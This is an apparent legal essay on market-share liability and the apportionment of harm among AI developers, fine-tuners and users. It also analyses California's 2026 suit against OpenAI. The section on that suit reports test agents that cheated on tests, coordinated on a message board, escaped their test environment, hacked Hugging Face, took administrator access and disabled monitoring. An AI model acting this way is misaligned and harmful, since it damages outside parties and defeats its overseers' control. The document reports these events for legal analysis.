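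Her other argument came from *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), in which blasting caps had injured thirteen children. The six manufacturers made up nearly the entire American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association, so the judge was willing to treat them as jointly controlling the risk. The DES industry was far larger and had no such arrangement, and its companies followed standards that the FDA had largely set.

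### How market-share liability works

By four votes to three, the court adapted the hunters' rule instead. Under Justice Mosk's majority opinion, a claim has four steps:

1. All the defendants made the product from an identical formula.
2. The claimant cannot identify the company that made the harmful unit and is not to blame for that.
3. The claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the product. Sindell said that six or seven companies had made 90% of DES, which would leave a 10% chance that the company responsible was missing from the case.
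4. Each company pays a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the harmful unit. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it made no DES until after she was born.

The majority justified this rule partly by arguing that negligent companies, rather than an innocent claimant, should bear the loss. It also relied on a calculation from a law review article. Suppose a company sold a fifth of all DES. If every claimant could identify the manufacturer, that company would pay all the damages in about a fifth of cases. Under the new rule, it pays a fifth of the damages in every case, so it pays about the same in total.

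Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even if it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's illness. He also complained that nobody could tell how much of the market was "substantial". The law review article had suggested 75% to 80%, but Mosk declined to set a figure. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that suing one company with 10% of national sales did not satisfy the "substantial" share requirement.

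Richardson is right about individual cases. The majority's calculation shows only that a company pays about the right total over many claims, so the rule is hard to defend when a product has injured only one person.

### Who bears the missing shares

*Sindell* did not settle who should bear the share of a company that was bankrupt or absent. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court assigned that loss to the claimant. Liability is several, so a claimant who sues companies with 90% of the market recovers at most 90% of her loss. The court rejected joint liability because a company's payment would then depend on its wealth rather than its market share. It also refused to increase the defendants' shares to total 100%.

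The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, faced nearly 500 pending DES cases when it adopted its own version of market-share liability in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989). It also chose several liability, but it measured each company's share of the national market. Litigants in California had spent years trying to establish shares for smaller areas before they settled on national figures.

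A company's national market share may differ greatly from its share of the harm in New York. The court therefore gave up the argument that each company would pay for roughly the injuries it had caused, and based liability on the risk each had created for the public at large. New York's rule is easier to administer, but it makes a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy pay even if it can prove that it did not make the claimant's pills. Judge Mollen, who dissented in part, would have excused companies that could prove this and made the rest jointly and severally liable.

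Washington's version gives companies a reason to produce their sales records. Its courts presume at first that the companies left in the case have equal market shares, so each of four companies would start at 25%. A company that proves its share was 10% pays only 10% of the damages, and the shares of the other three rise to 30% each unless they prove their own.

### Wisconsin's risk-contribution rule

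In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought market shares would be too difficult to define and prove. It allowed a DES claimant to recover her entire loss from a single company if that company had carelessly made or sold the type of DES her mother took. The company could avoid liability by proving that its pills could not have reached her mother.

If several companies remain, the jury divides the loss according to how much each contributed to the risk. It can consider each company's market share and whether the company tested the drug, warned of its dangers, took a leading role in getting it approved, or kept selling it after it should have known it was dangerous. A small company that ignored the danger might therefore pay more than a larger one that issued warnings.

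The court extended this rule to lead paint in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005, reproduced on FindLaw). Thomas said paint in two old houses had given him lead poisoning as a child. Manufacturers had made the pigment, white lead carbonate, using three different chemical formulas, but the majority considered the differences unimportant because lead was the harmful ingredient in all of them. It also allowed the claim even though Thomas had already received settlements from his landlords' insurers.

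The houses dated from 1900 and 1905, and someone could have applied the paint at any time until the 1978 ban on lead paint. A pigment company might therefore have to account for more than seventy years, compared with the nine months of pregnancy that a DES company had to account for. The majority answered that companies should not benefit from having sold a dangerous product for so long. That is a reason to have little sympathy for them, but it doesn't explain how an innocent company could clear itself.

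Wisconsin's legislature restricted the rule in 2011. The rule now generally requires a chemically identical product and defendants that together made at least 80% of what was sold in the state. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021) reports that about 170 lawsuits relied on the theory and that the first trials produced a $6 million judgment against three companies. A federal appeals court reversed that judgment in April 2021, ruling for one company and ordering a new trial for the other two.

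### Courts that refused the doctrine

Some states have rejected market-share liability even for DES. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa denied a remedy to claimants who could not identify a manufacturer, and the Iowa court thought any change should come from the legislature. In an Illinois case (Caselaw Access Project), twelve companies cleared themselves by showing that their pills were the wrong dose, colour or type, or that they had not supplied the clinic. The trial judge applied market-share liability to the remaining eight. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1990 because it considered the doctrine too great a departure from the rule that claimants must prove causation.

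New York has kept the doctrine close to its original facts. In *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co*, as summarised by Lexplug, appeal judges refused to extend it to lead paint, partly because the paints were not interchangeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court rejected it for handguns, which differ from one another and are often traceable. The claimants had accused the manufacturers of careless marketing, and a company's share of gun sales is a poor measure of how careless its marketing was.

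### The English asbestos cases

English courts faced a related problem in claims for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos at different times. Scientists could not tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so no worker could prove that any one employer had probably caused it. The House of Lords held that a worker needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased the risk.

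*Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned how much each employer then owed. Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of which was insolvent, and while self-employed. The Lords decided by four to one that an employer was liable only for its share of the risk, based on how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker. As in *Brown*, the claimant would bear any share that an insolvent defendant could not pay.

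Parliament reversed that result less than three months later. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes employers jointly and severally liable in mesothelioma cases. The Act covers no other disease, and in 2016 the Court of Appeal applied *Barker*'s rule of several liability to a lung cancer case.

*Fairchild* departs less from ordinary causation than *Sindell* does. Every employer in *Fairchild* had exposed the victim to asbestos, whereas most DES companies had never supplied the claimant's mother. Lord Hoffmann pointed out in *Fairchild* that a drug from one shop does not become more dangerous because another shop sells it too.

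### Three fine-tuners and a missing log

Market-share liability would not divide a loss among the developer, fine-tuner, tool provider and user in the four-party example, because all four contributed to the same post. It could help if any one of several companies might have filled one of those roles.

Suppose that fine-tuners A, B and C offer near-identical models, which handle 50%, 30% and 20% of debt-collection tasks. The logs that would show which model wrote the post are lost, and C is insolvent. To keep the calculation simple, assume that all three were at fault and that nobody else is liable for the $100,000 loss. Under several liability:

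```
One fine-tuner's payment = loss x its share of use

Victim's recovery = loss x combined share of those able to pay
                  = $100,000 x (0.50 + 0.30)
                  = $80,000
```

Under joint and several liability, A and B also cover C's unpaid $20,000. If they divide it in proportion to their own shares, A pays another $12,500 and B another $7,500. The table also gives the totals for 100 victims who each lose $100,000.

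| | One victim, several | One victim, joint | 100 victims, several | 100 victims, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | $50,000 | $62,500 | $5 million | $6.25 million |
| B pays | $30,000 | $37,500 | $3 million | $3.75 million |
| C pays | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Victims receive | $80,000 | $100,000 | $8 million | $10 million |
| Unpaid loss | $20,000 | $0 | $2 million | $0 |

With complete logs and 100 victims, we would expect A's model to have harmed about 50 of them, B's 30 and C's 20. A would owe $5 million and B $3 million, the same as under several liability. But C's 20 victims would recover nothing and the other 80 would recover in full, whereas without logs all 100 recover 80% of their damages.

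The match is only approximate, since chance affects which model each victim encounters. A would harm between 40 and 60 of the 100 victims about 96% of the time, so its $5 million payment would usually be within $1 million of the correct amount. With one victim, A caused either the whole loss or none of it, so its $50,000 payment is either $50,000 too low or $50,000 too high.

Under the ordinary rule, none of the 100 victims would recover anything, because no fine-tuner is more likely than not to have caused any particular loss. Several liability seems the fairest of the three rules when there are many victims. Joint liability compensates them fully, but it makes A and B pay $2 million for harm that C's model probably caused.

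### What the victim still has to prove

The calculation assumed that every fine-tuner was at fault, but market-share liability cannot establish fault. It replaces only the proof of whose product caused the harm. In *Thomas*, the claimant still had to prove that white lead carbonate had injured him and that the companies had breached a duty or sold a defective product. The companies could still argue that his lead came from water or soil, or that something other than lead caused his difficulties.

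All the defendants must be at fault, because otherwise an innocent company could pay for a careless one. In *Garcia v. Joseph Vince* (1978), a fencer injured by a defective sabre could not tell which of two companies had made it. The claim failed because only one was alleged to have made a defective sabre. If A had tested its model carefully and had good reason to release it, a victim could not make A pay simply because B and C had been careless.

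The doctrine does not establish intent either. The claimant in *Brown* wanted to sue for fraud on the basis of market shares, arguing that all the companies had made similar false claims about DES. The California Supreme Court refused because fraud depends on what each company knew or intended, which she could prove only by examining each company separately. Similarly, if A knew that its model regularly defamed people, that would not mean B knew it just because B sold a similar model.

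Proving that a company was careless may not be enough. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a claimant must connect the injury to the careless part of the company's conduct. If a fine-tuner failed to test its model, the victim has to show that testing would have prevented the accusation, perhaps because the fine-tuner would have delayed the release or added a safeguard. Market shares don't help show what testing would have changed.

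Another obstacle is that negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend negligence liability to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A model's false accusation of fraud would be a good candidate.

### Whether two models can be identical

The *Thomas* majority borrowed three meanings of "fungible", or interchangeable, from the legal scholar Allen Rostron. Products can be fungible because they do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk. Similar function and appearance explain why a claimant can't identify the manufacturer, but only equal risk makes market share a fair measure of the harm each company caused.

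Fine-tuned models can easily do the same job and write similar posts while failing at different rates. Suppose A's and B's models falsely accuse a debtor in 1% of tasks and C's does so in 6%. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 tasks.

| | Tasks | False accusations | Share of use | Share of false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5 | 50% | 25% |
| B | 300 | 3 | 30% | 15% |
| C | 200 | 12 | 20% | 60% |

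Dividing the loss by use would make A and B pay twice what their models' failures justify. Dividing it by false accusations would correct this, but the victim would then recover only $40,000 from A and B. C would also be more likely than not to have caused the loss, so A and B could argue that the ordinary rule applies and that the victim should seek payment from C, which has no money. Even Richardson accepted that market data could help prove that a particular company was probably responsible.

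Courts have tolerated some variation in risk. Each milligram of DES was equally dangerous, but the pills came in different doses. In *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992), a California appeals court treated brake pads as fungible because they contained roughly comparable amounts of the same asbestos fibre. On that reasoning, models with failure rates of 1% and 1.2% might count as fungible, while rates of 1% and 6% would be too far apart unless the court adjusted the shares.

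But a failure rate is much less stable than a dose. The same model might rarely produce false accusations when a user asks for polite reminders, but often produce them when told never to accept a refusal. A court would need tests that resembled how people used each model. If the results varied widely with the instructions, treating the models as different products would be safer.

### What would count as the market

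DES companies objected that reliable sales figures did not exist, that doctors prescribed the drug for several purposes, and that nobody had settled which period or area to count. The same difficulties arise with AI models. Many open-weight models are free, so there may be no sales to measure. Counting downloads would give a copy that nobody ran the same weight as one that handled a million tasks.

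The number of relevant tasks would be a better measure. The courts counted only DES sold for use in pregnancy, and by the same logic a court should count only debt-collection tasks in which the agent could publish. A model that dominated the market for writing code would then have no share if nobody used it to collect debts. The date of the post would also narrow the market, because a fine-tuner that released its model after that date could not have contributed.

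A tool provider might have these figures if it recorded which model each agent used. But records that detailed would often also identify the model behind a particular post, making market shares unnecessary. The doctrine would be most useful where a company had kept monthly totals but deleted the individual records, for example to protect users' privacy.

Washington's rule could help get the figures from the fine-tuners. Each would start with a presumed share of one third. If B proved that its share was 30% and nobody proved C's, A would be liable for the remaining 70% until it produced evidence that its own share was only 50%. If there were no reliable evidence, a pooled compensation fund might be more practical than a lawsuit.

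### Logs and the origin of a post

Good records would usually make market-share liability unnecessary. The user in the four-party example may know which model the agent ran, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can log each request. Open-weight models are harder to trace. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack, where victims will often struggle to show which open model the attacker used. This difficulty in proving liability can give a developer a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Market-share liability would weaken that incentive, because the developer could still owe a share of the damages when no one can trace the model.

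A watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, might identify the model from the post alone. But people who run an open-weight model themselves can often disable the watermark. Even a watermark that survived fine-tuning might identify only the developer's original model, which would not help a victim choose between A, B and C.

An agent's model can remain unknown even when the agent is known, as in the Shambaugh incident. If an agent switched between models fine-tuned by A, B and C during a single task, every possible source of the harm would be known. If all three were careless, the case would be closer to *Summers* than to *Sindell*, and a court might hold A and B liable for the whole loss.

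The reason for the missing logs should also affect the result. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. No one saw it happen, and the hotel had not provided the lifeguard that the law required. The California Supreme Court made the hotel's owners disprove causation, because their negligence had deprived the family of a witness. A fine-tuner that carelessly failed to keep logs it had a duty to keep could face the same burden, and might then have to pay for the entire loss instead of its market share.

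New York's rule would give fine-tuners less reason to keep records, because a company would have to pay for a post even if it could prove from its logs that its model did not write it. California's rule would release that company from liability, and it is the better choice for AI because a company that runs its own model can record which requests it handled far more easily than a drug manufacturer could trace a pill.

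## Public nuisance: California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a public nuisance claim against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after hundreds of the company's AI agents attacked another AI company without any person telling them to. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to. A state that sues over one can ask a court to make those who contributed to a danger remove it, whereas a person who sues for damages usually has to show which defendant caused which loss.

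Bonta's case is about how OpenAI ran its tests, so he does not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. But much of the case may depend on what OpenAI knew beforehand, and different employees knew different things.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to its technical report, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents running on the models began reaching the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems.

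OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for Redwood Research alongside the AI evaluator METR, describes the attack as an offshoot of cheating. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

Early estimates put the number of attackers in the Hugging Face incident at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI has since confirmed that there were about 700, according to Techzine's *700 OpenAI agents were behind the hacking incident at Hugging Face*. The Examiner says the attack lasted six days, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*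 says it lasted roughly two and a half. Both may be right, since the Examiner's figure matches the period from 8 to 13 July and the complaint's matches the break-in itself.

The disagreement over who discovered the attack is harder to resolve. Bonta says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. In both accounts, OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done until about a week after the break-in.

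Bonta also alleges that agents attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. Other agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

### What California alleges

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), OpenAI also allegedly failed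 to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

Some of the allegations concern the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

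### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of these three grounds. The table sets out each ground and the public nuisance claim.

| Claim | What California must show | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | A breach of some other law | Whatever the other law requires |
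| Fraudulent practice | Statements likely to deceive the public | None |
| Unfair practice | On one common test, harm that outweighs the practice's benefits | None |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, to which the defendant contributed | Usually at least negligence |

"Fraudulent" has an unusually wide meaning here. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that any customer relied on its promises. A company that believed its test environment was secure could still lose if its statements were likely to mislead. Intent matters more to the penalty, because the judge must consider whether the misconduct was wilful when setting the amount.

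The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations of this law and a related statute on false advertising. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it operates.

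Under the state's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. The defendant need not own the place where the harm occurs if it created the nuisance or helped to create it.

The state of mind required for public nuisance depends on the conduct. A defendant can be liable for causing the interference purposely, knowingly or negligently, and courts can impose liability without fault for abnormally dangerous activities. In cases about the promotion of harmful products, California courts have required actual knowledge of the hazard. Bonta's allegations cover both knowledge and negligence, since he accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards and calls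 the attack foreseeable, a term used in negligence law.

### Why California did not allege an intentional attack

Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly broke into another company's systems in this way would commit a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act punishes intentional access, and no employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, treat it as an open question whether a company can be liable under the Act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

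In Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose AI tool visits websites for its users, a court recently held that under the Act the user, not the tool, "accesses" a website (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)). That reasoning works when somebody has asked the tool to visit the site. OpenAI's staff gave the agents test problems and never asked them to visit Hugging Face, so attributing the access to OpenAI would not prove that OpenAI intended it.

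Conspiracy is no easier to prove, because the agents are not legal persons and cannot make an agreement in law, though seven hundred people who shared information and attacked the same target would look very much like conspirators. Even human employees of one company generally cannot form an antitrust conspiracy among themselves, because the law treats them as parts of a single business.

Bonta avoids these problems by treating the testing itself as the wrongful conduct. OpenAI did not intend the agents' attack, but it deliberately chose to run the tests, turn off safeguards and resume testing after earlier incidents. The state then has to show only that those decisions were unreasonable or that the company misdescribed them. It also doesn't have to calculate what Hugging Face lost, and a judge would decide the main claims without a jury.

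Florida's suit over harm allegedly connected to ChatGPT conversations is broader. It includes claims of negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, as well as public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The additional claims do not require intent either, but they usually require proof that the defendant caused particular injuries.

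### OpenAI's likely defences

OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company interferes with private rights rather than a public one. This argument has some force, because thousands of businesses that each risk being hacked do not obviously share a public right the way people share a river. California answers that every internet-connected system is at risk from the next loss of control. The state's definition of public nuisance depends mainly on how many people are affected, and its courts allow the state to remove a hazard before it injures anyone.

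OpenAI may also argue that the danger has passed because it has repaired its test environment. That would weaken the case for an order to remove the nuisance, but not the claim for penalties over past statements. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If such problems continued after the July repairs, a judge may be reluctant to accept that the danger has passed.

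A stronger defence is that the tests are valuable. Developers need to know what a model can do before they release it, and a test with every safeguard switched on could underestimate the danger. This is a good reason to run the tests, but not to run them in an environment that agents had already compromised. The judge would have to weigh the burden of better isolation or a longer pause against the harm it might have prevented.

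Pusateri's point that other labs have the same problem could help OpenAI show that it met industry standards. Courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, even though few other owners supplied them.

OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have predicted an attack on this target through a previously unknown flaw. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Under that rule, it is enough that OpenAI should have expected that agents built to exploit security flaws would attack somebody outside the company. OpenAI also could not avoid liability just by blaming the agents' autonomy, because California's AB 316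 excludes that defence.

The deception claim will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A statement that the company takes safety seriously is probably too vague to be misleading, but a promise of continuous monitoring can be checked against what its staff did.

Bonta described the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal answer as of early December 2026, and no court has ruled on the claims.

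### What a company knows when its employees know different things

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Its report shows how they were spread among its staff.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there had been internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | Incident responders | Agents in a hacking test were using the board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
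| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system |

Staff took the affected system offline on 5 July and added new restrictions, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that, at that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communications. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

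If a court required one person at OpenAI to have known everything relevant, it might find that the company knew very little. The leading case against that approach is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it did not report 31 withdrawals above that amount by a customer who presented several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank argued in part that no single employee knew both what the customer was doing and that the law required a report.

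The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. The jury convicted the bank, which was fined $1.24 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions. The court reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts and should not escape a duty because they have divided the knowledge too.

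The main objection is that adding together what different people know does not produce an intention. Suppose one teller knows that a customer has withdrawn $12,000 and another knows that such withdrawals must be reported. Between them they have all the relevant facts, but neither has chosen to break the law. The crime in *Bank of New England* required a wilful violation, and the judge addressed that separately, telling the jury it could find wilfulness if an employee had acted wilfully or if the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

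Later courts have distinguished knowledge from intent or rejected the doctrine. In *United States v. LBS Bank* (1990), a federal judge wrote that employees' knowledge can be added together but specific intent cannot. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims to the government. The court worried that a company could then owe triple damages even if nobody there knew a claim was false.

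If its employees' knowledge is added together, OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had communicated with one another, reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal system. This is strong evidence that the company knew of a serious risk. It does not show that the company was practically certain agents would attack an outside company, or that anyone wanted them to, but California's claims do not require proof of either. The decision to resume testing would matter more if California wanted to prove indifference, though the new restrictions are evidence that staff took the problem seriously.

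The doctrine also covers only what employees actually knew. Some agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI's report does not suggest that staff noticed at the time. Records that nobody has read may show careless monitoring, but not knowledge. The agents' own messages raise a newer problem, because they show that 700 agents had information about the attack while it was happening. If courts treated agents like employees, OpenAI would count as having known about the attack from the start. The company would then be responsible for knowledge that no person in it had, and liability on that basis is better argued for openly, as strict liability.

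The doctrine combines only the knowledge of one company's employees, because a company chooses its employees, can require them to report what they learn, and benefits from their work. It has no such control over another business. By 16 July Hugging Face knew about an intrusion, and OpenAI's staff knew that their agents had misbehaved, but the law would not treat either company as knowing both facts until one told the other.

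The same limit applies in the four-party example. A court could not combine what the fine-tuner knows about its model's persistence with what the tool provider knows about unchecked posts, unless one was acting as the other's agent or they were business partners.

### Lead paint and opioids

Public nuisance has been most controversial where many companies sold lawful products over many years. State courts have reached opposite results on similar facts.

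In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten California cities and counties won against three companies that had made or sold lead paint. An appeals court held that the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. The court required actual knowledge, which it could infer from circumstances in which a company must have known, but evidence that a company should have known was not enough. The local governments did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall. The companies were jointly and severally liable for a fund to remove the hazard. The trial judge had set the fund at $1.15 billion, but the appeals court limited it to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

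Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar claim in 2008, overturning a jury verdict against three companies. It held that lead poisoning in private homes did not interfere with a public right, and that the companies no longer controlled the pigment when it harmed children.

Opioid cases divided in much the same way. In 2022 a federal judge applying California law found that Walgreens had substantially contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco, because its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions for years without proper checks. Walgreens was liable even though drug makers, distributors, doctors and illegal dealers had also contributed, and it later agreed to pay the city $230 million. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The company had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids and did not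 control them after sale, and the court thought public nuisance law should not become a general way to regulate lawful products.

The strongest reason to doubt these claims is that a defendant may no longer control the nuisance, and it makes little sense to order a company to stop something it can't stop. But OpenAI controlled the models, the test environment and the decision to continue. A developer that releases open weights, as in the four-party example, is closer to a paint company. To use *ConAgra* against that developer, California would have to show that it promoted a harmful use of the model while knowing of the danger. Even then, the false accusation in that example would make a weak public nuisance case because it harmed one debtor rather than the public.

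### If the agents had belonged to several companies

Suppose 700 agents had carried out the same attack through a shared message board, but 500 belonged to company A, 193 to company B and 7 to company C. None of the companies knew its agents were working with the others'. Blycha and colleagues anticipate this kind of cooperation, in which agents from different organisations use unlawful means to pursue a common goal.

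The public nuisance claim would be the most likely to survive. California courts ask whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance, which does not require an agreement between defendants. C could argue, as Johnson & Johnson did in Oklahoma, that its 1% share was too small to matter. But the number of agents is a poor measure of contribution. If one of C's seven agents obtained the access that all the others used, C may have contributed more than B.

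The deception claim would have to be proved separately against each company. If A had promised continuous monitoring and C had promised nothing, only A could have misled the public about monitoring. The claim that the testing was unfair would also depend on each company's safeguards and reasons for running its tests.

Knowledge would be the weakest part of the case. If A's staff had seen the message board in May and B's staff had discovered a compromised system in July, California could not combine the two companies' knowledge. It could still argue that each company should have known of the danger, particularly after the Hugging Face attack was widely reported. That argument would support a negligence claim but not one that requires actual knowledge.

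Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together four days before Bonta filed his suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents that include an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. These are separate events at different companies, so the nonprofits do not need a theory of joint action. But private claimants under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property.

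The remedy would also need to change. In the lead paint case, any of the three companies could pay to remove paint that another had sold. C could also help pay to repair the damage A's agents caused, but it could not secure A's test environment, so California would need a separate order against each company.

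## Statutes that assign liability along the AI supply chain

California's case against OpenAI depends largely on what the company knew, promised or should have expected, because the state is relying on general laws that predate AI agents. Legislators can spare claimants from having to prove some of this. California has already barred one defense in AI cases, and the European Union will soon make companies pay for certain injuries caused by defective software, even if the companies were careful.

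### The defence that AB 316 removes

AB 316 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant, and bars them from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, defendants may still raise any other defence, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that somebody else was at fault.

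The barred argument had little success before the ban. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites only one defendant who used it, Air Canada, which lost. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to a funeral and claim a discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

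Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would bar any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or to another party's fault. The version they opposed in June 2025 had no clause preserving such evidence, but the enacted version has one.

That clause allows an argument very close to the barred one. In the four-party example, the user can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own, but may still say that no reasonable person would have expected an agent chasing an invoice to accuse anyone of fraud. Both arguments rely on evidence that the agent behaved unpredictably, so judges will have to stop defendants from using foreseeability to revive the autonomy defence.

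Under AB 316, claimants must still prove every element of their case, including intent where the law requires it. A University of San Diego (2025) letter supporting the bill called it a clarification of what even its opponents thought the law should be. The bill's main effect is to keep courts focused on the people and companies behind an AI system.

### Defective software under the EU directive

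Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim of a defective product does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The directive applies to products that companies first supply in the EU on or after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can learn after its release, and how other products that people can be expected to use with it might affect it. A manufacturer therefore cannot automatically blame the other product when a combination of the two causes harm.

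The maker of a component, such as the language model inside a debt-collection program, is liable if the component was defective and made the whole program defective. This resembles the component-part doctrine that helped keep Google as a defendant in *Garcia*. The program's manufacturer is liable too if it integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the program's design, or the manufacturer's instructions, caused the defect.

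A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define a substantial modification. If they don't, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also change the hazard or increase the risk. The modifier is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

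Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help. A court presumes that a product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the court requires
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

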